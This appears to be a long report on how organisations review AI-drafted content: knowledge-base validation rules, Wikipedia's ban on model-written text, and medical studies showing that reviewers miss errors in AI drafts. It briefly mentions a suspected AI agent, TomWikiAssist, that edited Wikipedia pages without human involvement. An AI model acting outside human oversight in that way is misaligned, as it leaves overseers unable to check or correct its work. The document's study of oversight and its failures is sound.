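For Experience Based articles, the Consortium for Service Innovation's rule is "reuse is review", meaning that employees review an article when they use it. Its *Technique 4.1*, from an earlier edition of the guide, estimates that staff rarely or never reuse up to 80% of articles. If the shop wrote 1,000 articles a year and spent 15 minutes reviewing each, it would spend 250 hours, up to 200 of them on those rarely used articles. *Technique 2.1* recommends improving an article while using it, partly because the employee has the customer's problem in front of her.

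Speed is another reason. The Consortium argues that support knowledge starts to lose value 30 days after somebody discovers a problem, and that many organisations without KCS take 60 to 90 days or more to publish an article. The Consortium certifies people and software in KCS, so it has a stake in these estimates.

Other organisations review articles before publishing them. The *Knowledge Base Workflow* of GitLab, a software company, requires a technical reviewer to check every new article first. This protects the first customer to read an article, who under KCS may be the person who discovers its faults.

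Validation through use works best when a wrong answer quickly causes a problem that people notice. If the descaling instructions don't clear the blockage, the customer complains and somebody corrects the article. A customer who reads "You have 60 days" has no reason to complain until the shop refuses her parcel weeks later. By then, staff may have reused the article many times without a complaint. Policy articles therefore need approval from someone who knows the policy, and KCS allows for this by restricting who can edit them. In Salesforce's *Manage Article States*, "Validated" likewise means that the team has completed any legal review the article requires.

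A team can combine both approaches. ServiceNow's *Knowledge workflows* (2026) describes one publishing process that requires a manager's approval and another that publishes immediately, and each knowledge base can have its own process. In *HR Articles that need Legal to Review*, a 2026 discussion on ServiceNow's forum, one reply recommends a single knowledge base with a "Requires legal review" field. Articles marked this way go to the lawyers before the usual approval. The shop could require the same review for articles on refunds and warranties, and validate its coffee machine tips through use.

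### When a model writes the article or uses it

Under KCS, staff should use a Not Validated article only if it fits the customer's situation and they trust the answer. When the shop's model retrieves the 60-day article and repeats it, nobody has made that judgement. If the software logs each of these answers as a reuse, three of them would start the conveyor belt's timer, even though answers copied from the article can't confirm it. The shop should count a reuse only when an employee has judged the answer or a customer has reported that it worked.

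In the previous edition of *Technique 5.2*, the Consortium required the customer to confirm that a reused article had resolved the issue before the article could move from Not Validated to Validated. The 2026 edition requires only that the employee is confident in the article and that it meets the content standard. That is a weaker safeguard if the employee's confidence comes from having asked the same model.

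The 2026 rules on article state assign roles only to people, not to models. A cautious team could treat the model as a permanent Candidate, whose drafts stay Not Validated until a trained person has reviewed them. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Common Challenges at the Intersection of KCS and AI* quoted advice in 2025 that would fit this approach, to treat language models "like really smart interns—helpful, but not infallible". In ServiceNow, the team would have to enforce the rule itself, because a model's draft becomes Validated when a Contributor publishes it, even if the Contributor hasn't read it.

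The Consortium for Service Innovation's other public advice on AI is general. Its *Technique 3.4* says that drafts generated from case notes help with new articles but don't replace the work of improving existing ones. Its *Connecting Agentic AI to KCS and Intelligent Swarming* calls AI agents "workers, not tools", but leaves ambiguity, risk and exceptions to people. Its *Knowledge-Powered AI* says that members are discussing who should own model-written content and how to review it. The Consortium also listed capturing knowledge from "AI-powered conversations" as a topic for a members' meeting scheduled for June 2026. The shop's employee did this when she saved the 60-day answer.

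None of this specifies who must approve a draft written by an AI model. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* says more guidance on "the care and feeding of AI tools" is due within a year. Consortium members already have access to a more detailed document.

Software companies mostly leave the review to their customers. ServiceNow's *Generate a knowledge article from the CSM Configurable Workspace and classic environment* shows that when the AI finishes a draft, the employee sees a message to "review it for accuracy before saving". ServiceNow's *Now Assist in Knowledge Management* makes customers responsible for testing the tool and providing human oversight. Microsoft describes an agent that drafts and publishes articles "with administrator oversight", which could mean that administrators read every article or only monitor the process.

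A reminder is easy to ignore. A ServiceNow employee who posts as glennguzzo built a stricter version that stops authors from submitting an article for publishing until an AI quality check rates it satisfactory on four points. Such a check may catch a missing step or a confusing title, but a clear, well-organised article with the wrong refund period could still pass.

### A gate for the 60-day article

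The following gate is hypothetical. It starts when the shop's employee saves the model's answer as a draft article.

1. **Record the drafting model and its sources.** The draft carries the model's name and version and links to the texts it used. Here, the only link is to a customer's chat. A chat isn't approved content, so the employee has to attach the approved refund article.
2. **Run a groundedness check.** The checker should reject "60 days", which the attached article contradicts.
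3. **Require a named reviewer.** The person responsible for refunds reads the draft beside the approved article, then corrects, rejects or approves it under her own name.
4. **Bind the approval to the exact version.** Her approval covers the text she read and no other.
5. **Reset the approval on any edit.** The edited text becomes a new draft, while the approved version stays in use.
6. **Set an expiry date.** The approval lapses on that date unless somebody renews it.
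7. **Let retrieval see approved versions only.** The model can't answer from drafts, outdated versions or expired articles.

Step 7 would have stopped the error from spreading as soon as the employee saved it, because no later search could have found the draft. Steps 2 and 3 then give the shop two chances to catch the error before approving the draft. The checker had already missed "60 days" in the original chat, so it might miss it again. The reviewer has the correct figure in front of her, but she could also miss the error.

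The choice of source in step 2 matters because many tools write drafts from past conversations. Salesforce's *Create New Knowledge Articles* describes drafts based on incident records, and NICE's *Generating Knowledge Articles* describes drafts based on transcripts of customer interactions. If somebody promised 60 days in one of those conversations, a draft that repeats the promise will pass a check against that conversation alone.

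### Edits and expiry dates

Exceptions for small edits can weaken step 5. GitLab lets authors republish an article after minor changes without another technical review, but even a one-character edit, such as changing "30 days" to "60 days", can change the article's meaning. In ServiceNow, an edit normally creates a new version, but its *Article versioning changes* (2025) explains how administrators can exempt certain fields, such as the expiry date. An employee could then postpone an article's expiry without anyone approving it again. Staff can also make an outdated version current again, so the shop should cancel a version's approval when it withdraws the version.

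The shop's other refund error, the cut to 14 days that nobody added to the article, would pass the first five steps because the article was correct when the reviewer approved it and nobody edited it afterwards. An expiry date limits how long such an error lasts. If the policy changes at a random point in the review cycle and nobody notices until the next review, the article is wrong for half a cycle on average, or about six months with yearly reviews. In *Are your Valid to timeframes decreasing due to AI?*, another discussion on ServiceNow's forum, one commenter recommends reviewing policy articles every 90 to 180 days, which would reduce the average to between 45 and 90 days.

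The same reply recommends tying these reviews to the organisation's process for managing changes. The shop could delay a new refund period until somebody has updated the approved article and every article that step 1 links to it. This would prevent the 14-day error, provided the links are complete.

Default settings can undo an expiry rule. ServiceNow sets a new version's expiry date to 1 January 2100 if the knowledge base has no validity period, according to its *Check out a published article and create a new version*. Retiring an article also doesn't automatically retire its translations, so a German customer might still read about the 30-day period after the English article has gone.

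### Limiting the model to approved articles

The shop's retrieval filter in step 7 should require that an article is published, validated, current and unexpired. In ServiceNow, filtering only for published articles would admit those that trainees had published as Not Validated. Filtering only for Validated articles could admit outdated versions, which keep their old confidence value and, according to ServiceNow's *Knowledge article states* (2026), remain readable by end users. People who open an outdated version see a notice with a link to the latest one, but a model that receives only the article's text doesn't get that notice.

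In its advice on preparing a knowledge base for AI, ServiceNow (2026) recommends limiting question answering to "high-quality, optimized KB articles". Its checklist covers formatting, descriptive data, age, duplicates and popular searches. These criteria help the search find a suitable article, but an article can meet them all and still give the wrong refund period.

A strict filter may remove most of an old collection. In *Scaling Knowledge Cleanup Efforts to Support AI*, a forum discussion from June 2026, a company with about 35,000 articles reports that many had gone over a year without review by anyone responsible for them. Checking them all by hand was impractical, so the company asked whether it could give the AI only approved articles at first. One respondent explains how to do this with search filters, starting with the most valuable articles and adding others as they meet a set standard.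 The respondent advises the company to define "validated" first, and warns that some of ServiceNow's AI features limit their sources in other ways.

The shop would have to test the filter separately for each feature. It could save an unapproved draft about an invented product and then ask each feature about that product. If a feature describes the product, the filter isn't keeping unapproved drafts from that feature.

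## English Wikipedia's rule against model-written text

The gate for the shop's 60-day article lets a model write the draft and relies on a checker and a reviewer to catch its mistakes. English Wikipedia bans model-written text from its articles under a guideline that its volunteer editors adopted on 20 March 2026. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*.

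### What the guideline bans and allows

The central rule in Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) is that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". An earlier guideline from November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), ruled out only new articles written "from scratch", so an editor could still add model-written paragraphs to an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors had regarded the earlier rule as a placeholder.

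The new guideline has two exceptions, and some other uses fall outside the ban.

| Use of a model | Allowed? | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting article text | No | – |
| Basic copyedits to the editor's own text | Yes | Review the suggestions and make sure the model has added no content |
| Translating an article from another language's Wikipedia | Yes | Check the translation, which requires knowing both languages |
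| Suggesting outlines, gaps or sources | Yes | Judge each suggestion before acting on it |

The first version of the copyediting exception allowed "refinements". A week later the wording was "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's information page on large language models counts fixing spelling or splitting an overlong sentence as basic copyediting, but rephrasing a passage as rewriting. Editors have to review even small changes because a model can alter the meaning so that the cited source no longer supports the text, for example by shortening "may cause" to "causes".

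According to Wikipedia's page on LLM-assisted translation, a translation must have an inline citation to a reliable source for every claim that readers are likely to challenge. This protects against both translation mistakes and errors in the original article, which even an accurate translation carries over. Translators may keep the raw output in their user pages or in draft space while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

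A written instruction to check a model's output does not guarantee that anyone will check it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organisation whose contractors translated articles by pasting them into chatbots. A spreadsheet for its translators also included instructions to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT for suggestions, and to change content only after checking that Gemini was correct.

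### A claim has to be in the source it cites

According to the guideline, model-written text is banned because it often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. One of these is verifiability, which means that readers should be able to find a claim in the source cited for it. A groundedness checker applies a similar test, but Wikipedia also requires the source to be reliable and published.

Another policy forbids original research, including any conclusion that an editor reaches by combining sources when none of them states it. A checker given two documents might accept such a conclusion because it follows from the two combined, but a Wikipedia editor should remove it.

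Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, tested how often model-written text meets the verifiability standard. It published the results as *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* in January 2026. The organisation used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 new articles that its participants had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178 of them. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

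They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. As with the legal research tools, confirming that a source exists would not have caught these errors.

Wiki Education did not report the same check for articles that Pangram had not flagged, so the study does not show how much worse the flagged articles were than students' own writing. Some of the claims that failed verification may have been true.

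The articles date from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 panel at which Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. He said their usual failure is in linking a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the panel, had found at least one unverifiable passage in every piece of flagged student work he checked. These are two people's observations, and neither gave an error rate.

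### Seconds to write, hours to check

People also write text that fails verification, but writing it takes them time. A chatbot can produce an article with 50 cited sentences in under a minute. Seo and colleagues spent four minutes rereading each of their difficult examples. At that pace, an editor would need more than three hours to check the article. The editor may also have to find a copy of a book or pay for access to a journal.

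Wiki Education's staff think they spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the participants spent creating them. They also concluded that checking a model-written article takes longer than researching and writing one themselves. If that is right, a model's draft saves no time for an organisation that checks every claim. The shop's reviewer has an easier job, because she compares a few sentences with one short article on her screen.

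Wikipedia relies on volunteers to deal with model-written text. When editors debated faster deletion in 2025, one complained that the "lies and fake references" in AI output took experienced editors an enormous amount of time to clean up, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. By early 2026, reports about model-written text made up a growing share of the cases sent to administrators, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* includes a quote describing editors as "being overwhelmed".

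Software that edits without a person involved would make the imbalance worse. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that such an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

According to the information page, the person who adds the text is responsible for checking it. An editor may remove text known to be model-written without identifying an error in it, and anyone who wants to keep it has to show that it complies with the policies. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content describes a similar approach to editors with a history of AI use. Others may revert these editors' changes without reviewing them, and before restoring the text, somebody has to check that the sources are reliable and support it.

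This approach will remove some accurate text. Wikipedia's editors rejected a ban in 2023 as too harsh, partly because models made some of them more productive. Wiki Education advises against pasting in any chatbot text, but it is more lenient than the guideline when it finds some. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff first remove flagged text from live articles. They then ask the participant to confirm each claim and quote the paragraph that supports it, and they allow the text back if she can. The guideline has no exception for text verified this way.

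The shop could adopt the requirement to quote the evidence. An employee submitting a model's draft would paste the supporting sentence from the approved refund article beside each claim. She would probably notice that no sentence gives 60 days, and the reviewer would not have to search for one.

### How much new text is model-written

Estimates of model-written text on Wikipedia depend on detectors, because most people who paste it in don't disclose it. In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University estimated that models had been involved in about 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created that August. They had set their detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, which were almost certainly written by people. If the detectors made false alarms at the same rate on the new articles, about one flag in five was wrong, since

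1% / 5% = 20%

Detectors also miss some model-written text, so the true share could still have been above 5%.

Wiki Education's first audit flagged a similar proportion, 178 of 3,078 articles or 5.8%, but that figure is an average over several years. Pangram flagged none of the articles from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the share then rose each term until spring 2025. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Mississippi, working with Ross, also gave Pangram student edits from as far back as 2015, without their dates. It classified everything written before ChatGPT's release as human.

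Pangram therefore seems to raise few false alarms on finished prose, although it raised more on bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much model-written text Pangram misses. If Pangram flagged 10% of articles with no false alarms, the true share of model-written articles would be 12.5% if it caught 80% of them, or 20% if it caught only half.

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began emailing participants whenever Pangram flagged their text. The share of student work flagged fell from its spring peak to just above 10% by the first half of 2026. Of everyone Wiki Education supported in autumn 2025, 5% had text flagged in live articles, compared with the 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. The emails probably helped, since some participants removed their text after receiving one. But every participant could receive them, so there was no comparison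 group, and some people may have learned to disguise model-written text. Pangram gave Wiki Education free access to the detector, and Pangram's chief executive spoke on the September panel.

These figures don't represent Wikipedia as a whole. Wiki Education supplies about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, but it trains them and tells them not to paste chatbot text. Other new editors may never have read the rule.

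### Finding and removing it

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair model-written text. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how they work. An editor who notices suspicious wording compares the text with its citations, then checks the same author's other recent additions. A search tool can show who added a particular sentence. The editor can then fix or delete the text, talk to its author or take the case to a public noticeboard.

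One article they repaired was about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. A model had written part of it and cited real German and French sources that were off topic. The French one described a different creature. An English-speaking editor who checked only that the links worked would have found nothing wrong.

The response depends on the kind of evidence the editors have.

| Evidence | What it can justify |
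|---|---|
| Wording typical of a chatbot | A closer look at the text, but not sanctions against its author |
| A high score from an AI-text detector | A closer look, but not speedy deletion |
| A claim missing from its cited source | Correcting or removing the claim |
| Near certainty that a model wrote the text, for example because its author admits it | Removing the text without listing its errors |
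| Clear signs that nobody reviewed a model-written page | Speedy deletion of the whole page |

Speedy deletion lets an administrator remove a page without the usual week-long discussion. In August 2025, editors added a criterion, G15, for unreviewed model output. It covers pages with leftover chatbot replies, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", odd chatbot markup, or invented or unrelated citations, according to 林 and Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link, and one bad citation is not enough to justify speedy deletion. The page's author can object.

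A leftover chatbot reply shows that a model wrote the page and that nobody read it carefully before publishing. Deleting that line removes the clearest evidence but may leave every false citation in place. The information page describes G15 as an exception whose conditions seldom apply. Editors handle most model-written articles through slower deletion procedures or move them back to draft space.

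Style and detector scores are weaker evidence because they don't show whether the text is accurate or whether someone checked it. Some people naturally write like a chatbot, and paraphrasing or unusual formatting can mislead a detector. At the error rate in the 2024 Princeton estimate, deleting every flagged article would have removed about one human-written article for every four that involved a model. Scores are more useful for choosing what to read first, which is how Wiki Education uses Pangram.

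Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also tried to catch model-written text earlier. Its visual editor warns people when they paste text that carries hidden data from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can remove the text, or keep it and give a reason. The warning doesn't appear without the hidden data, so someone who retypes an answer won't see it. The feature also doesn't check whether the sources support the text.

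### The German rule

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The German edition banned model-written articles in February 2026, a month before the English edition did, but by a narrower margin. Almost two-thirds of participants voted for the ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The English and German editions both allow translations made with a model's help. The German rules also let editors use a model to find errors and do research, while the English guideline lets them use one to suggest basic copyedits. The difference may be small in practice, because English editors may also use models for research and to spot structural problems in an article. The Chinese edition is at an earlier stage, as its AI cleanup project was still a placeholder page in October 2026 and a related project was still being planned.

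### Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite approach with Grokipedia, which it launched on 27 October 2025. Its model, Grok, wrote some of the articles, and others came from Wikipedia, some nearly word for word. Readers can suggest corrections and new articles but can't edit the text. At launch, articles carried a notice that Grok had fact-checked them, and Musk said even this first version was better than Wikipedia.

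The design avoids Wikipedia's shortage of volunteers. A model can draft articles on subjects nobody has chosen to write about, and it could recheck thousands of articles overnight after a source changes. The design's main weakness is that the same model writes and checks the text, so it may miss its own mistakes.

In November 2025, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, although much of their content came from Wikipedia. They also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Because Wikipedia's own ratings favor its articles, the researchers also used quality ratings from outside scholars and found the same pattern. They compared the sources' reputations,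 so their results don't show how often Grokipedia's sentences match its sources.

Other AI systems can pass on Grokipedia's errors. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times while answering a little over a dozen questions. The newspaper chose the questions, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users see such citations. But it does show that a model can use an article written by another model as evidence, much as happened with self-authored articles in the retrieval experiments.

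### Model-written sources behind human-written articles

Even with a ban on model-written text, a model's errors can enter Wikipedia when a person copies them from a source that a model wrote. The information page tells editors not to cite such works unless a reliable publisher has checked them for accuracy, but editors may not recognise them. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. More than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of those sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026).

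An editor who accurately summarises such a site in her own words still complies with the ban on model-written text, so someone also has to assess the site. Wikimedia is working with Next to identify these references, and since September 2026 a filter on English Wikipedia has flagged new citations that may come from an AI tool.

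## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages: what human review catches

The shop's gate relies on a reviewer noticing the wrong refund period in the model's draft. Biro and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with doctors in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. More than 100 American health systems use AI to help with patients' online messages, and in many of them a model drafts a reply that a doctor edits before sending.

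According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

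At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it and still left the error in. A record of edits therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer checked the facts. Afterwards, 18 doctors reported that they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

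Like the shop's 14-day policy, the vaccination error doesn't look wrong in the draft, so a reviewer has to know the current advice or look it up. Most doctors also missed the misspelled medicine, even though that error was visible on the page.

With only 20 doctors, a catch rate of 35% has a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful, although they may also have had fewer distractions than in a clinic. They reviewed AI drafts throughout, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

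### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and disregard information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The shop's reviewer would make an error of commission if she approved "60 days" because the draft sounded certain, and an error of omission if she skipped that sentence because the checker had accepted it.

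People also overlook mistakes in text written by other people, so a missed error isn't enough to show automation bias. Better evidence comes from comparing decisions with and without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

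Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

### Past accuracy, time pressure and fluency

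Reviewers may check a system less carefully after it has been right many times. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
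|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw those suggestions.

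Review may also weaken as models improve and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

A better model can reduce the number of mistakes that reach customers even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of drafts and reviewers catch 60% of those, so 4% of drafts go out with a mistake. If a newer model makes a mistake in only 2% of drafts and reviewers catch 30% of those, 1.4% go out with a mistake.

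The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, it appeared to make them rely on that advice more heavily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports the same pattern and suggests that the frequency may not have changed partly because of how the researchers simulated time pressure.

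Researchers have also proposed that fluent writing makes readers less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

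### What doctors do with drafts in practice

Doctors in real clinics reject many bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford Health Care. Clinicians had used only 132 of them. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, were less common in the used drafts.

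Some subtle faults were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care. The largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, which could easily be chance. The checker was also unreliable, since its detailed error labels matched a physician's on only half of 100 messages. Because it examined the drafts before anyone edited them, the results don't show how many errors reached patients.

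Low use of AI drafts doesn't always mean that staff reviewed them carefully. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so reading many of the drafts served no purpose. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations found that drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Some staff may have ignored drafts because writing their own reply was quicker.

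Review seems to work better when reviewers have their own basis for a judgement. Rosbach and colleagues found that AI advice improved pathologists' overall performance, and that wrong advice overturned correct initial estimates at a rate of only 7%. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly agreed with the doctors.

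Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The shop could show its reviewer the customer's question and the approved article, and have her type in the refund period before the draft appears. If she has just typed "30 days", she is unlikely to overlook "60 days" in the draft.

### Highlighting suspect claims

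Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a program on summaries of medical records and consultations. It highlights summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the highlights. GPT-5 had determined which omissions and unsupported sentences were real.

| | Without flags | With flags |
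|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician found | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician found or the program flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes omissions that the program flagged but the clinician ignored. The increase in what clinicians found on their own could be due to chance. Clinicians edited flagged unsupported sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%), so the flags can't explain the rise from 47% to 56%. After editing, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The flags brought more errors to the clinicians' attention, but the study doesn't show that this improved the final summaries. The study was also small, and its three clinicians were among the paper's authors.

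Highlighting suspected errors can make people edit more without directing their edits to the right places. In *QE4PE* (2025), people corrected machine translations with or without such highlights. Those working from English to Italian edited more than twice as much with them, whichever method produced the highlights.

Simpler signals did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases had planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial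 tested both signals together, so we can't tell which one helped. One rating per case may be easier to act on than the 25 flags per document that Bedi and colleagues' clinicians saw.

### Showing the source beside each claim

Putting a source passage next to each claim should help most when the two are quick to compare. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. A reviewer can quickly compare a claim with one sentence from the refund article, but a three-page extract might only make the claim look well supported.

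A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The shop's outdated article could have the same effect, because a reviewer who sees "30 days" on both sides of the screen has less reason to ask whether the policy has changed.

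Placing passages beside a draft's claims doesn't reveal what the draft leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that model judges were poor at noticing facts missing from medical notes. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the incomplete notes. The researchers didn't test this with people, but the shop's reviewer could also check a draft against a list of conditions, as with the warnings in the coffee machine manual.

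### How false alarms wear reviewers down

A checker that raises too many false alarms can teach people to ignore it. A reviewer opens the first few flags, finds nothing wrong, and spends less time on the next ones. If one flag in four is right, as in the earlier calculation for a 5% base rate, there is a 24% chance that five flags in a row will all be false:

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

The sixth might be the wrong refund period. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid.

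Even in a medical setting with expert-written guidelines, about half of a checker's flags can be wrong or debatable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags, of which 284 marked real hallucinations, 235 were the checker's own mistakes, and 87 came from differences between sources or between guideline versions. Items flagged in all four test conditions were real hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one, so a reviewer could start with the flags that recur.

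A second automatic pass can also remove false alarms before they reach a person. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested this on 1,000 radiology reports. Adding a step to verify each suspected error cut the reports that needed human review from 192 to 88 and more than doubled precision, without reducing the number of real errors found.

Fewer flags carry a different risk, because people may assume that anything unflagged is correct. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions partly restored it. But withholding predictions also made clinicians more likely to fail to treat patients who needed treatment. The shop could reduce this risk by telling its reviewer how many errors the checker typically misses.

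### Planted errors, second reviewers and samples

Reviewers differ greatly in what they catch. Without flags, the three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of words missing from reports. An organisation that relies on one approver should therefore measure that person's catch rate.

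The shop could measure its reviewer's catch rate directly by changing a deadline or deleting an exception in some drafts, then counting how many of these planted errors the reviewer finds. It would need about 90 planted errors to estimate a 35% catch rate to within ten percentage points, and its software would have to keep those drafts from being published. The medical experiments used planted errors to measure reviewers, but they didn't test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert.

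A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors that the first one misses. If each catches 35% of errors and their misses are independent, together they would catch about 58%:

1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58

The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch and the second reader may read less carefully if she knows someone has already approved the text. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading of radiology reports as expensive and imperfect, and notes that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors.

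Sampling takes less work, but a weak reviewer can make the articles look more accurate than they are. Suppose 5% of the shop's approved articles contain an error, and someone rereads 50 of them. A perfect reader would have an 8% chance of finding no errors. A reader who catches 35% of errors would have a 41% chance of finding none, and the shop might wrongly conclude that its articles had no errors. Someone whose catch rate the shop has measured should check the sample against the source, claim by claim.

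### The cost of checking every claim

Seo and colleagues spent four minutes on each of their difficult examples. At that rate, an article with 40 claims would take 160 minutes to check. Simple claims would take less time, but the reviewer would still need far longer than most approvers have.

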